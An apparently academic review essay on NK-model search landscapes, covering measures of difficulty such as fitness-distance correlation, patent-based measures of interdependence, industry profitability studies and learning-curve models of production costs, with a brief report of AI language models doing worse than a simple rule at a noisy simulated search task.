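Someone who knows the hierarchy needs very few trials. They first try one switch in each pair, then try reversing one pair in each group of four, and so on. This takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 trials with eight choices, and N − 1 in general. With 64 choices, they need 63 trials, while a searcher who changes one choice at a time faces about 4.3 billion peaks.

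K does not distinguish H-XOR from a fully linked random landscape. The top level of H-XOR depends on every choice, so K is 7 in both when N is 8, although no knowledge of the pattern would help in the random landscape.

### Why K/N is a poor measure of difficulty

According to Vuculescu and colleagues, K/N does not capture whether interactions are positive or negative, or whether a landscape has neutrality or deceptiveness, as well as not capturing hierarchy.

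A landscape is neutral where neighbouring configurations perform equally well. Neutrality can let a search leave a local peak without any change in K. The shop chain in the first section, where K is 1, was stuck at 000, with a performance of 0.60. Suppose its managers cannot notice differences of 0.10 or less, and sometimes make changes that seem to make no difference. They can then drift to 001 (0.50), and from there to 101 (0.60) or 011 (0.40). Both are one step from the global peak at 111 (0.90). Once the chain reaches 111 it will stay, because any single change would lower its performance by at least 0.30.

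Simulations by Lobo, Miller and Fontana, which Vuculescu and colleagues cite, suggest that neutrality helps search on rugged landscapes but only slows it on smooth ones. Neutrality seems plausible in organisations, since many choices, such as single hires or promotions, have no immediate visible effect on performance.

A landscape is deceptive if its slopes lead most searchers away from the global peak. Suppose an organisation can adopt any of four practices, and only their number matters:

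| Practices adopted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Adding a practice lowers performance until the organisation has all four. This landscape has two peaks, while a random landscape with the same N and K (4 and 3) has 3.2 peaks on average. Even so, an uphill search from a random start reaches the global peak only one time in eight.

One measure that detects deceptiveness is the fitness-distance correlation, which Jones and Forrest proposed in 1995. It is the correlation between a configuration's performance f and its distance d from the global peak, where distance is the number of decisions on which the two differ:

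ρ = C / (σ_f × σ_d), with C = (1/m) × Σ (fᵢ − mean f)(dᵢ − mean d)

The sum runs over m configurations, and σ_f and σ_d are the standard deviations of performance and distance. If ρ is −0.15 or lower, performance tends to rise towards the global peak, and Jones and Forrest call the landscape straightforward. Between −0.15 and 0.15 the landscape is difficult, because performance is a poor guide to where the peak is. At 0.15 or higher it is misleading. For the four practices, ρ is 0.34. NK landscapes are straightforward up to K = 3, and as K rises further, ρ quickly approaches zero.

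The measure has its own weaknesses. Calculating it requires knowing where the global peak is, and Vuculescu and colleagues concede that it does not capture neutrality. It can also miss the effect of size completely. The correlation ρ is −0.51 for both the shop chain and the ninety-decision problem made of thirty such chains, because adding identical separate groups leaves it unchanged. Both problems therefore count as straightforward by this measure, although an uphill search usually finds the global peak in the first and almost never in the second.

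### The same problem with different moves

Vuculescu and colleagues objected to assuming a fixed search rule because the searcher's moves matter, and the shop chain's eight configurations show how much. In each row of the table, the searcher starts from a random configuration and chooses randomly among the moves that improve performance.

| Moves allowed | Peaks | Chance of reaching the global peak |
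|---|---|---|
| Change one decision | 2 | 69% |
| Change exactly two | 3 | 50% |
| Change one or two | 2 | 66% |
| Change any number | 1 | 100% |

If the chain always changes exactly two decisions, the configurations split into two halves with no route between them. The chain reaches 111 in one move from 001, 010 or 100, and never reaches it from 000, 011, 101 or 110. A chain that can change either one or two decisions does slightly worse than one that changes one at a time, because it also has more routes to the trap at 000.

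Vuculescu and colleagues do the same with a landscape of eight decisions and K = 3. Changing exactly two decisions at a time again splits it in half, and one half is easier to climb than the other. They also treat each configuration as a binary number that can only move to the next number up or down, so 153 leads only to 152 and 154. This makes the landscape very rugged. They present this as an illustration of a single landscape, not a general result.

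### What NK modellers can reply

Much of this criticism applies to K/N as a summary, which modellers do not have to use. They can report N, K and the interaction pattern separately, as Rivkin and Siggelkow did.

The NK model can also represent neutrality and deceptiveness, because a contribution table can hold any numbers. The four practices form an NK landscape with K = 3 if all four contributions equal the performance shown in the table, and rounding the contributions produces ties. Several researchers have already built neutral versions of the model. Strongly deceptive landscapes are uncommon in NK studies because researchers usually fill the tables at random.

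Modellers can also change the search rule. Giving extra moves to a searcher who can change one decision at a time can reduce the number of peaks but never increase it, because a peak is a combination that no available move improves. The usual count of peaks is therefore an upper limit for any searcher who can make single changes. At K = 0 this limit is one, so the contrast between independent and interdependent decisions does not depend on people searching exactly as Levinthal's firms do. However, extra moves can still lower the chance of finding the best peak, as the shop chain shows.

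The reply does not address the objection that modellers who fill the tables at random assume real problems look like typical random landscapes. Laboratory experiments cannot test this assumption, because the experimenter builds the landscape.

### When measurements are noisy

In the alien game, participants learn exactly what each picture is worth. Organisations seldom get such clear results, and measurement errors can make a search fail even when interactions are weak.

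Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five AI language models a simulated laboratory search. One of its landscapes is an NK landscape with K = 1 and four positions with twenty options each, which makes 160,000 candidates. Each model could make 60 measurements, with a typical error of 7.3%, and then had to name the best candidate. It could use each measurement to test a new candidate or retest an old one. The environment rejected orders for candidates outside the top 7%.

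On this landscape, all five models ended with a worse candidate than a simple rule did. The rule tries small changes to its current best candidate and occasionally retests that candidate. Its final pick was worth 7.87 on average, compared with 7.62 to 7.76 for the models' picks and 8.76 for the global peak.

Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely retested. It explored about as well as the simple rule, but its final pick was worth 0.38 less than the best candidate it had measured, compared with 0.23 for the rule. Ruggedness cannot cause this loss, because the model had already measured a better candidate. Three other models used 75 to 94% of their measurements for retesting and found too few good candidates. Noise does not fully explain their failure, because they still used at least half of their measurements for retesting when every reading was exact.

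The error is large enough to make a single reading unreliable. If two candidates are worth 8.0 and 7.6, one reading of each ranks them wrongly 31% of the time. Averaging four readings of each lowers this to 16%, but uses eight of the 60 measurements.

Noise also makes size matter when decisions don't interact. In an NK landscape with K = 0, changing one decision shifts performance by 1/(3N) on average, which is 0.033 with ten decisions and 0.0033 with a hundred. If each reading of performance has a typical error of 0.02, an organisation that takes one reading before a typical change and one after it will judge the change correctly 88% of the time with ten decisions, but only 55% of the time with a hundred. To reach 88% with a hundred decisions, it would need a hundred times as many readings for each decision. It would need far fewer in total if it varied all the decisions at random and compared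 averages, because every reading would then help to estimate the effect of every decision. The problem would also be smaller if the error shrank as the organisation grew, for instance because separate errors in each contribution partly cancelled out.

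## Patents and industry profits

Laboratory experiments show how people search, but only on landscapes that an experimenter has built. Records of real searches are needed to test whether real problems get harder because they have more parts or because the parts interact. Those records do not contain N or K, so researchers have inferred them, mostly from patents and in one case from a survey of research managers.

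### Inventions as combinations

Fleming and Sorenson (2001), in *Technology as a Complex Adaptive System*, treated an invention as a combination of components and inventors as searchers on a landscape of possible combinations. They counted how often later patents cited each of about 17,000 US patents from May and June 1990, as a sign of its usefulness.

The US Patent Office files inventions under classes and finer subclasses, mainly according to what they do. Fleming and Sorenson used the number of subclasses on a patent as N. They inferred K from earlier patents, presuming that a subclass inventors have combined with many different others works with almost anything, while one that keeps appearing with the same few depends on them.

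*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Ganco, 2013) notes that Fleming and Sorenson's regression can include N, K, the ratio K/N and the squares of all three. The regression also adjusts for the usual number of citations in a patent's technology classes. The main result was that patents with an intermediate level of interdependence received the most citations. Fleming and Sorenson took the decline in citations at high levels of interdependence as a sign of the complexity catastrophe, but they also concluded that invention differs from biological evolution in important ways.

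*Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, explains to managers how interdependence between components affects invention. Inventors can reliably make small improvements when components hardly affect one another. When components are tightly coupled, most attempts fail but a few lead to breakthroughs. IBM, Xerox and others spent millions on inkjet printing and produced fragile machines, because the chemistry of the ink, the layout of the resistors that heated it and the shape of the electrical signal all affected one another. Hewlett-Packard succeeded once its engineers understood the physics of superheated liquids.

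The NK model produces a similar curve. In Kauffman and Weinberger's larger simulations, searchers reached higher peaks at K = 2 than at K = 0, and the lowest peaks when every decision affected every other. Results improved at first because the peaks were higher, not because search was easier. If the same is true of inventions, only the falling part of the patent curve is evidence that interdependence makes search hard.

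The regression's coefficients do not directly give the effect of size. Leave out the squares, and suppose that the logarithm of expected citations is

a × N + b × K + c × K/N

An inventor who goes from three components to four while K stays at 2 lowers K/N from 0.67 to 0.50. If a is the coefficient on N and c the coefficient on K/N, the effect of the extra component is a − 0.17c, and it changes with the size of the invention and the value of K. A positive coefficient on N would not by itself show that larger inventions do better. Ganco found that K/N by itself gave the same results as the full set of terms, but he was studying inventors' job moves. As earlier sections showed, simulated landscapes with the same K/N can have very different numbers and heights of peaks.

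### One patent, two measures

Lee and Alnahedh (2016), in *Industries’ Potential for Interdependency and Profitability*, set out how to calculate K. For each subclass, one first works out how easily inventors have recombined it:

ease = different subclasses it has appeared with / earlier patents in the subclass

K = number of subclasses on the patent / sum of their eases

Take an invented patent for a coffee machine, with three subclasses.

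| Subclass | Earlier patents | Different partners | Ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater | 200 | 80 | 0.4 |
| Pump | 100 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Valve | 50 | 25 | 0.5 |

The eases add up to 1.5, so K = 3/1.5 = 2.0 and K/N = 0.67.

Ganco uses another formula. For each subclass on a patent, he finds the share of that subclass's patents that also carry each of the patent's other subclasses, and adds up these shares. K is the average of the sums. Suppose a patent combines heaters, pumps and valves, which appear on 200, 100 and 50 patents in total. Heaters and pumps have appeared together on 20 patents, heaters and valves on 10, and pumps and valves on 10. The heater scores (20 + 10)/200 = 0.15, the pump 0.30 and the valve 0.40. The average gives K = 0.28, and dividing by the three subclasses gives K/N = 0.09, which is about the average for the inventors in his data.

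The two measures have different scales, so the gap between 2.0 and 0.28 means little by itself. A better test is to change the patent records without changing the coffee machine. In one version, every earlier patent has a duplicate with the same subclasses. In the other, the patent office splits the valve subclass into two that always appear together.

| | K, Fleming and Sorenson | K/N | K, Ganco | K/N |
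|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Every earlier patent has a twin | 4.0 | 1.33 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Valve subclass split in two | 1.9 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.21 |

Doubling the number of patents while the number of partners stays the same doubles Fleming and Sorenson's K. K/N then exceeds 1, which is impossible in the NK model, where K is at most N − 1. Ganco's measure does not have this problem. The clerical split, which raises N from 3 to 4, lowers K/N by about a quarter on one measure and more than doubles it on the other.

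The measures also treat larger inventions differently. Fleming and Sorenson's K is in effect an average over subclasses, so adding a subclass of average ease leaves K unchanged and lowers K/N. Ganco's K sums the links to all the other subclasses, so it grows with N when all pairs are equally linked. If each subclass shares 10% of its patents with each of the others, K is 0.2 for three subclasses and 0.9 for ten. Whether larger inventions have a higher K therefore depends partly on the formula.

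A subclass can also look more interdependent because it is older. Suppose inventors combine a subclass with one partner at a time, picked at random from a hundred others with no restriction on the choice. On average, it will have appeared with 9.6 different partners after 10 patents, 63 after 100 patents, and all 100 after 1,000 patents. The ratio of patents to partners, which is what K measures, rises from 1.05 to 1.6 and then to 10.

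Lee and Alnahedh's data cover more than 1.93 million patents with application dates from 1901 onwards. They averaged the patent scores by industry for each year from 1988 to 1996. In every industry they could follow for more than one year, the score at the start was below the average for the whole period. They attribute such increases to refinement, meaning that inventors kept improving known combinations faster than they found new ones. That is possible, but a growing stock of patents would produce the same trend even if inventors worked the same way. Lee and Alnahedh recognised this risk and first ran their tests with the scores fixed at their 1988 values.

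Scores also depend on how far back the patent record goes. *Innovation through exaptation and its determinants* (Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing, 2016) applied the Fleming and Sorenson measure to 19,076 patents from 1991 but looked back only to 1975. A longer record would usually raise a patent's score, so the size of scores cannot be compared across studies.

### Interdependence or habit

Even a perfect count of past combinations would show what inventors did, which is only indirect evidence of what the technology required. The dissertation *Structure of a firm's knowledge base and the effectiveness of technological search* distinguishes interdependence, an inherent relationship between two pieces of knowledge, from coupling, a decision about how to combine the search across them. Inventors may have combined pumps and valves because neither works without a redesign of the other, or because the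 same engineers learned about both.

Familiarity also affects citations. AcaWiki's *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search* summarises a 2001 paper in which Fleming found that inventions were more useful when they combined familiar components or refined familiar combinations, but less useful when inventors had already used the combination heavily. The last two findings suggest that usefulness rises and then falls as a combination becomes more familiar, the same pattern that Fleming and Sorenson found for interdependence.

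The usual control for familiarity is narrow. Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing follow Fleming in counting earlier patents with exactly the same set of subclasses, and give recent ones more weight. If heaters and pumps had appeared together on 500 patents but never with this valve, the coffee machine would have a familiarity of zero.

The best evidence that the measures capture interdependence comes from a survey in which Fleming and Sorenson asked patent holders how much a change to one module of their invention would require changes to the others. Lee and Alnahedh report that the answers had a correlation of 0.30 with the patent measure. That is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two share only about 9% of their variation, so the measure would often be wrong about which of two inventions has more interdependent modules.

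Ganco asked two semiconductor experts to rate 22 patent classes as low, medium or high in complexity, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with his patent-based measure. He calls the check crude because it compares whole classes rather than single patents. Some classes clearly don't match. For example, the experts gave semiconductor device manufacturing 2.5 out of 3, but it ranked ninth from the bottom on his measure. His question also described complex inventions as having unique rather than standard components, so the experts may have been rating novelty as well as interdependence.

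### What citations measure

Patent citations measure the later use of inventions that succeeded well enough to be patented. They don't record the inventors who gave up or the trials that came before a success. If nine out of ten inventors working on tightly coupled technologies fail and the tenth produces an excellent patent, the citations will make the search look easy. Of the four measures of difficulty in the first section, only the average height of the peak has a rough counterpart in patent data.

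Technologies with the same average number of citations per patent can also differ greatly in value. MIT Sloan Management Review cites work in which a patent with 14 citations was worth 100 times as much as one with 8. If the same growth rate applies below 8, a patent with 2 citations is worth a hundredth of one with 8. If every patent in one technology has 8 citations, and half the patents in another have 2 and half have 14, both technologies average 8, but the second's patents are worth about 50 times as much on average. One would expect the second pattern from coupled components, which give many failures and a few breakthroughs, but a regression on the average number of citations would show no difference.

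Inventors may also cite complex inventions less often because they cannot build on them, as Rivkin's work on imitation would suggest. *Informational Complexity and the Flow of Knowledge across social boundaries* uses patent citations to trace how knowledge spreads. Its main finding is that the gap in citation rates between insiders and outsiders, such as people inside and outside the inventor's firm, is greatest at intermediate complexity. If insiders can still build on a moderately complex invention while outsiders cannot, citations depend on who can use an invention as well as on how good it is.

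Patent citations also contain errors. Corsino, Mariani and Torrisi, in *Firm strategic behavior and the measurement of knowledge flows with patent citations*, compared citations with inventors' own reports of what they had drawn on. The errors were systematic and depended on firms' patent strategies, such as reducing the risk of imitation or lawsuits. They could bias the results if firms in complex industries patent differently, whereas random errors would only add noise.

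### How well the model fits invention

An inverted U is weak evidence for the NK model, because many theories predict that a moderate amount of something is best. Ganco (2017), in *NK model as a representation of innovative search*, therefore tested the model's full set of predictions against patent data, using the common patent measures of complexity. Earlier tests of single predictions had given mixed results. He found that the fit was imperfect but better than researchers had thought, and he noted limits on where the model applies and when the measures are useful. This is the most favourable result for the model in this literature, but it relies on the kind of measures described above, so a good fit could partly reflect how researchers build them.

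Ganco's earlier study gives more indirect support, because it concerns what happens to knowledge after the search. He followed 25,339 inventors at large US semiconductor firms from 1973 to 2003, and found 1,166 moves to other firms and 141 inventors who founded start-ups. He compared only inventors who worked for the same firm in the same year. When K/N was one standard deviation higher, inventors were 13% less likely to join a rival and 17% more likely to found a company, relative to staying. Those who joined a rival were about 40% more likely to take a co-inventor along.

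This agrees with Rivkin's argument that a rival cannot easily use part of an interdependent design. A new firm has no existing activities that the design must fit, which may be why complex knowledge leaves through start-ups. But because Ganco used only the ratio, the results do not show whether inventors whose patents have many components behave differently from those whose patents have few.

### Profits at moderate interdependence

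Interdependence might affect whole industries by making good ways of working hard to find. Lenox, Rockart and Lewin (2006), in *Interdependency, Competition, and the Distribution of Firm and Industry Profits*, simulated competing firms that search for efficient sets of activities. Average profits were highest at moderate interdependence. When interdependence was low, nearly every firm found an efficient way to operate, and competition removed the profits. When it was very high, hardly any firm did, so there was little value to share.

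Harder search makes it less likely that several firms find the best design, but also more likely that none do. Suppose ten firms look for the best design, and a firm earns 100 if it alone finds it but nothing if a rival finds it too. If each firm has a 50% chance of success, the industry's expected profit is only 1, because several firms almost always succeed. At 10% it rises to 39, and at 1% it falls to 9, because usually nobody succeeds.

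Changing the number of decisions can produce the same curve. In the earlier example, decisions come in blocks of three, a search solves each block with probability 0.7, and K is always 2. The industry's expected profit is 20 with 12 decisions, 38 with 18 and 3 with 48. A peak in profits would therefore support the idea that moderate difficulty is profitable, but it would not show whether the difficulty came from interdependence or from the number of decisions.

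Lenox, Rockart and Lewin (2010), in *Does interdependency affect firm and industry profitability*, tested the prediction on 3,452 firms in 109 US manufacturing industries from 1988 to 1996. They measured profitability by Tobin's q, roughly a firm's market value divided by the value of its assets. They measured interdependence using the Carnegie Mellon Survey of Industrial R&D, conducted in 1994, which asked research managers to estimate the percentage of their product innovations whose competitive advantage was protected by the product's complexity, and likewise for processes. Lenox and colleagues averaged the answers within each industry.

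Among individual firms, profitability rose and then fell with interdependence, as they had predicted. For industry averages they found only a rise that was statistically clear. When they allowed for a curve, the estimates were

0.934 × interdependence − 0.633 × interdependence²

and the squared term was not significant. This curve peaks at 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average industry scored 0.38, and the highest published score was 0.67, for electronic components. (The survey's confidentiality rules kept the scores of 47 industries out of print.) Nearly all the industries in the sample were therefore on the rising part of the curve. That is fair evidence that complexity protects profits from competition. It is hardly evidence that too much complexity stops firms finding good solutions.

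The survey question makes even the first conclusion less secure. Managers reported whether complexity had protected an advantage, and an industry whose firms say yes is likely to be profitable almost by definition. They may also have been thinking of a product with many parts, one whose parts interact, or both, so their answers cannot be used to separate N from K. Some of the rankings are odd, with makers of cookies and crackers scoring 0.60, above semiconductors at 0.52 and aircraft at 0.44.

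### A second test with patents

Lee and Alnahedh repeated the study with the patent measure, which let them add 26 industries that the survey had missed. The evidence that industry profitability peaks at moderate interdependence still fell short of the usual standard in the original 109 industries, but it was strong in all 135 together. They estimate that average q rises from 0.84 at the lowest interdependence to 1.06 at a moderate level, then falls to 0.10 at the highest. A rise of one standard deviation from the lowest level was associated with an increase of 0.19 in average q, compared with 0.06 for research spending, 0.08 for advertising and 0.04 for industry growth.

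Few industries lie on the falling side of the curve. The peak is at a score of 48, close to the 1988 average of 44, but the steep drop depends on scores far above that. The highest in 1988 were 97 for watches and clocks, which were among the 26 additions, and 79 for cigarettes. It is hard to believe that cigarettes are much more interdependent than aircraft, which scored 34. Patents per partner may measure how long and how narrowly an industry has been inventing.

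The position of the peak also depends on the method. Lee and Alnahedh also compared each industry with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference between industries, such as concentration in one region. The peak then moved from 48 to 78, while the average score over the whole period was 54, with a standard deviation of 14. On that estimate, most industries in most years could have raised their profitability with more interdependence. But this method relies on changes in the scores over time, which a growing stock of patents can distort. The regression removes any trend common to all industries, but not differences in how fast their patents accumulated.

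There is less support for the theory's prediction that profitability varies more within interdependent industries, with a few firms standing out at the top, because only a few firms find good solutions. Across Lee and Alnahedh's industries, interdependence had a correlation of only 0.10 with the variance of q and −0.01 with its skewness, which would be high if a few firms stood out. These correlations have no controls, and the theory does not predict a linear relationship, so they are only mild evidence against it.

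The survey and patent scores are meant to measure the same property, but their correlation was only 0.26 across the 62 industries with published survey scores. At least one of them may well be measuring something else.

### Many simulations and few tests

*Effective Search in Rugged Performance Landscapes* (Baumann, Schmidt and Stieglitz, 2019) reviews 71 simulation studies. Lee and Alnahedh (2016) knew of only one earlier test of the predicted link between interdependence and industry profits, and both that test and their own use data that end in 1996. Simulations are more common because a modeller can set N and K with two lines of code, whereas a researcher who studies firms has to decide what counts as one decision and then find out which decisions affect which others. Researchers can get both numbers from hand-drawn maps of firms' activities, but N can differ by a factor of two between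 two maps of the same company.

Arend (2022), in *Balancing the perceptions of NK modelling with critical insights*, argues that researchers have become too trusting of NK models. Simulations produce large amounts of output that looks like data, and few reviewers have built such a model, since doctoral programmes seldom teach it. He lists two dozen doubtful assumptions, including that firms know exactly what each alternative is worth, change at no cost and learn nothing from the path they have taken. The standard model also gives every firm the same fixed landscape, with the same best design. He adds that K describes technical links between yes-or-no choices and misses much of the interdependence that managers have to handle, such as interdependence between people.

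Whether size matters depends partly on how much performance is assumed to be lost with each change. At K = 2, Kauffman and Weinberger's searchers made 4 changes on average with 8 decisions and 45 with 96, and reached about the same performance. If each change lowers performance by 0.005, the smaller search loses 0.02 and the larger one 0.23, which is more than the gain of about 0.21 over a random start. Size would then be a serious burden even with K unchanged. If the loss per change instead falls in inverse proportion to N, because each decision is a smaller part of a larger organisation, the total loss is roughly the same at both sizes. The model does not show which assumption is right, and the patent and profit studies do not measure the loss per change.

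Modellers can reply that every model leaves things out and that they have already relaxed many of these assumptions. Arend lists versions in which firms have memories or simplified mental pictures of the landscape, or differ in how many alternatives they can see. He answers that if these changes are important enough to publish, the original model must be missing something important, yet most new studies go back to it. This is a fair criticism of the field's habits, but it does not show that the basic results are wrong. For example, a landscape with K = 0 has one peak whether or not firms remember and learn.

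A stronger reply is that a simulation can change N or K while holding everything else fixed. Real industries differ in both at once, as well as in age, regulation and much else. Arend accepts a version of this when he compares NK models to wind tunnels, which are useful for testing designs under controlled conditions. But he objects that organisation researchers often treat the results as observations, and he would use the model only alongside other methods. Ganco's 2017 comparison with patents is the nearest equivalent here to checking wind tunnel results against real flights.

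Present measures are also poorly suited to some questions that new models raise. *Search and Performance in Ecosystems* (Zeijen, Marengo and Brusoni, 2023) presents an NK model in which interdependence can vary, because digital technology increasingly lets firms redesign the architecture of their products. If firms can choose which parts depend on which, K is partly a result of their search rather than a fixed feature of the problem. But Ganco's measure assumes that the link between two subclasses stayed the same from 1973 to 2003, which he admits is not entirely realistic.

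## Production costs and the design of products

Patent citations and profits show little of the search that came before them, but a record of production costs over decades shows how much each further round of attempts improved a product. Since T. P. Wright's 1936 study of aircraft production, researchers have often found that the cost of a unit falls by about the same percentage each time the total number made doubles. A typical fall is 20%, so the 200th unit costs 80% as much as the 100th, but the percentage varies a good deal between products.

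*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) explains both the regularity and the variation with a model of trial and error on linked components. The model simplifies an earlier one from *The Production Recipes Approach to Modeling Technological Innovation* (Auerswald, Kauffman and two others, 2000).

### Why cost falls as a power of the number of attempts

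In the model, a product has n components, which may be parts or steps in a production process, and its cost is the sum of the component costs. Changing one component changes the costs of d components, counting itself. If all components have the same number of links, d is K + 1. For example, a factory that replaces a forklift with a conveyor belt changes the cost of moving boxes and perhaps also the costs of packing and storage. In each attempt, the engineers pick a component at random and draw new random costs for it and the other components it affects. They keep the new costs if the total for those components falls, and otherwise return to the old ones.

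Suppose first that there are no links between components, and that a new cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A component that starts at 1 costs 1/(t + 1) on average after t attempts, which is 0.10 after 9 attempts and 0.01 after 99. Successes become rarer as the cost falls, and a component that costs 0.10 improves on only one attempt in ten.

When components are linked, an attempt succeeds only if the cluster's d new costs add up to less than its old total, C. If C is at most 1, the chance of this is C^d/d!, so halving C divides the chance of success by 2^d. A success still saves the same proportion of the cost on average. Each halving therefore takes 2^d times as many attempts as the one before, and cost falls in proportion to the number of attempts raised to the power −1/d.

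New costs need not spread evenly. McNerney and colleagues let the chance that a single new cost falls below a small value x be proportional to x^γ, where γ measures how hard it is to improve one component. At γ = 1, halving x halves the chance, and at γ = 2 it quarters it. After many attempts t, the result is

cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

The table shows what this means at γ = 1.

| d | Cost left after twice as many attempts | Cost left after ten times as many | Increase in attempts needed to halve the cost |
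|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 2-fold |
| 2 | 71% | 32% | 4-fold |
| 3 | 79% | 46% | 8-fold |
| 5 | 87% | 63% | 32-fold |
| 10 | 93% | 79% | 1,024-fold |

Making ten times as many attempts cuts the cost by 90% when components are independent, but by only 37% when each change affects five of them. The usual 20% saving per doubling corresponds to a γd of about 3.

### Where the number of components matters

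The number of components, n, does not appear in the exponent. It does appear in the full solution,

c(t) = c(0) × (t/t₀ + 1)^(−1/(γd))

because t₀, roughly the number of attempts before the curve settles into its long-run slope, is proportional to n. An attempt changes d components out of n, so the same proportional saving in a cluster lowers the total cost less in a larger product.

A product with 1,000 components therefore needs a hundred times as many attempts as one with ten to cut its cost to the same share of its starting level. After that, each tenfold increase in attempts saves the same percentage on both. If the number of attempts grows in proportion to the number of components, for instance because each component has its own team, the larger product's cost starts falling just as soon. Extra links between components have a more lasting effect, because they reduce the percentage saved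 throughout the search.

Size matters less in a more interdependent product, because extra attempts do little to reduce its cost. After a given large number of attempts, doubling n doubles the remaining cost if d = 1, but raises it by only 15% if d = 5.

All this assumes that d stays the same as products grow. In the engineering maps that Rivkin and Siggelkow collected, K was 3.8 for a car brake system with 13 elements and 5.8 for a jet engine with 111. If every element had the average number of links and γ were 1, ten times as many attempts would cut the brake system's cost by 38% and the jet engine's by 29%.

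### Bottlenecks

Components in real products differ in how many others they affect. McNerney and colleagues show that, as a result, a few components can determine how quickly the product's cost falls. Engineers can lower a component's cost by changing the component itself or another component that affects it. In the long run, most of the improvement comes from whichever of these changes affects the fewest components.

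A design structure matrix is enough to find the bottleneck. The one below is for an invented coffee machine. A mark means that changing the column's component changes the cost of the row's component.

| Cost of | Heater | Pump | Valve | Casing | Easiest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater | x | | | | 4 |
| Pump | x | x | | | 2 |
| Valve | x | x | x | | 1 |
| Casing | x | | | x | 1 |
| Components affected | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | |

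The bottom row counts the marks in each column. The last column gives, for each row, the smallest of these counts among the components that affect it. The valve can improve by itself, so its easiest route has a value of 1. The heater improves only if all four costs change at once, so its value is 4. The largest value in the last column is the design complexity, d*, and it replaces d in the exponent:

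d* = the largest, over all components i, of the smallest d_j among the components j that affect i

Here d* is 4, and at γ = 1 making ten times as many attempts cuts the cost by 44% in the long run. If the engineers redesigned the heater so that it affected only itself and the pump, d* would fall to 2 and the saving would rise to 68%. Removing the link from the pump to the valve would leave d* at 4, so the long-run rate would not change.

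The number of bottlenecks affects how steadily costs fall. McNerney and colleagues ran 50,000 simulations for each of three designs with seven components. In one design, four components shared the highest value, and costs fell smoothly because their good and bad luck partly cancelled out. In another, a single component was the bottleneck, and costs stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped sharply. If all components have the same d, each is a bottleneck, so a product with more components improves more steadily, just as results become more predictable with size in problems made of separate blocks.

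The value of d* depends on how detailed the engineers' map is. McNerney and colleagues note that a map of whole systems, such as a vehicle's electrical and fuel systems, will generally give a different d* from a map of individual parts.

### Slow progress and local peaks

A firm in the NK model gets stuck because it runs out of single changes to try. McNerney and colleagues assume an unlimited supply of new ways to make each component, so some attempt can always succeed and there are no local peaks. In their model, interdependence lengthens the wait for a successful attempt but never ends the search.

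In practice, slow progress in the cost model can look like being stuck on a local peak. Suppose every component in a cluster already costs a tenth of its maximum, with γ = 1. The next attempt succeeds one time in 10 if d = 1, one time in 3,840 if d = 5, and one time in 3.6 million if d = 10. A manager in the last case would see a flat cost curve and could reasonably conclude that the design had reached its limit. A firm on a local peak needs to change several decisions together or start again somewhere else, whereas in the cost model more attempts of the same kind are enough, if the firm can afford them.

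The two kinds of difficulty can rank designs in opposite orders. The next table compares two patterns, each with 12 components and 11 interactions. The peak counts come from the NK model, and the d* values come from the rule above.

| | One component affects all the others | One component's cost depends on all the others |
|---|---|---|
| Local peaks in the NK model | at most 2 | 58 on average |
| Design complexity, d* | 12 | 2 |
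| Saving from ten times as many attempts, γ = 1 | 17% | 68% |

In the first pattern, engineers can improve the central component only by redrawing all 12 costs at once. In the second, the cost that depends on everything can improve by itself, and changing any other component disturbs only two costs. Part of this contrast comes from the harsh assumption that engineers judge a new central component immediately, on the first costs they draw for everything around it. Real engineers would probably rework the other parts before deciding, which would make the central component less of a bottleneck.

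McNerney and colleagues accept that random attempts are a crude model of design, and that an engineer who knows the technology should do better. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) adds another limit. It describes two groups of people whose patterns diverge as they make more attempts, and notes that search models of this kind explain the power law but not the divergence.

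### A test on 27 technologies

The prediction that more interactions mean slower improvement is testable. To compare technologies by year instead of by number of attempts, one needs to know how fast attempts accumulate. If they grow by g a year in logarithmic terms, a cost proportional to attempts^(−1/d) falls by g/d a year. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, reach a similar formula:

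yearly improvement rate = A × g / d

In their version, g is the growth of usable ideas across all of science and technology. Inventors carry these ideas from one field to another. The factor A reflects how performance changes with a design variable such as size. For example, doubling the size of a blast furnace lowers its cost by about 40%.

Basnet and Magee then tested the role of d in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* (2016), which a journal published the next year as *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*. They compared 27 technologies whose performance had improved by 3% to 65% a year. They used the wording of patents to measure interactions because they could find a map of the design, which would have been the natural measure, for only one technology with a known improvement rate.

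Basnet and Magee read 60 patents on batteries, capacitors, wind power, solar cells and CT scanners, looking for passages that described conflicts between functions, dependence between components, or side effects. In one patent, for example, a capacitor needed a seal to keep its electrolyte from leaking and damaging nearby parts. They listed 30 words that tended to appear in such passages and narrowed them to six: *prevent*, *undesirable*, *requirement*, *fail*, *disadvantage* and *overcome*. They dropped *problem* because it signalled an interaction only 58% of the time, and *parasitic* because it never appeared in the patents for 12 of the technologies. They then counted how often the six words appeared per 100,000 words in the 100 most-cited patents for each technology.

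The improvement rate correlated at 0.56 with the inverse of this count, which would happen by chance about twice in a thousand times. The rank correlation, which does not depend on the shape of the relationship, was 0.63. In 20 random selections of 14 technologies, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, so no single technology produces the result. The result is also more credible because Basnet and Magee chose the words for their frequency, spread across fields and meaning in context, none of which involves improvement rates.

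A correlation of 0.56 leaves about 69% of the variation unexplained. Basnet and Magee attribute part of this to the missing factor A and part to noise in the word counts. They dropped genome sequencing because its patents contain so many chemical formulas that the count was meaningless.

### Other explanations

The six words may measure something other than interactions. An inventor who writes about failures and disadvantages may be describing components that are hard to improve individually, which is γ rather than d. Aircraft had the highest count, and because of safety their patents would probably mention failure and its prevention often. Safety rules could also slow improvement directly. Slow improvement could even cause the high counts, if patents in such fields keep describing the same unsolved defects.

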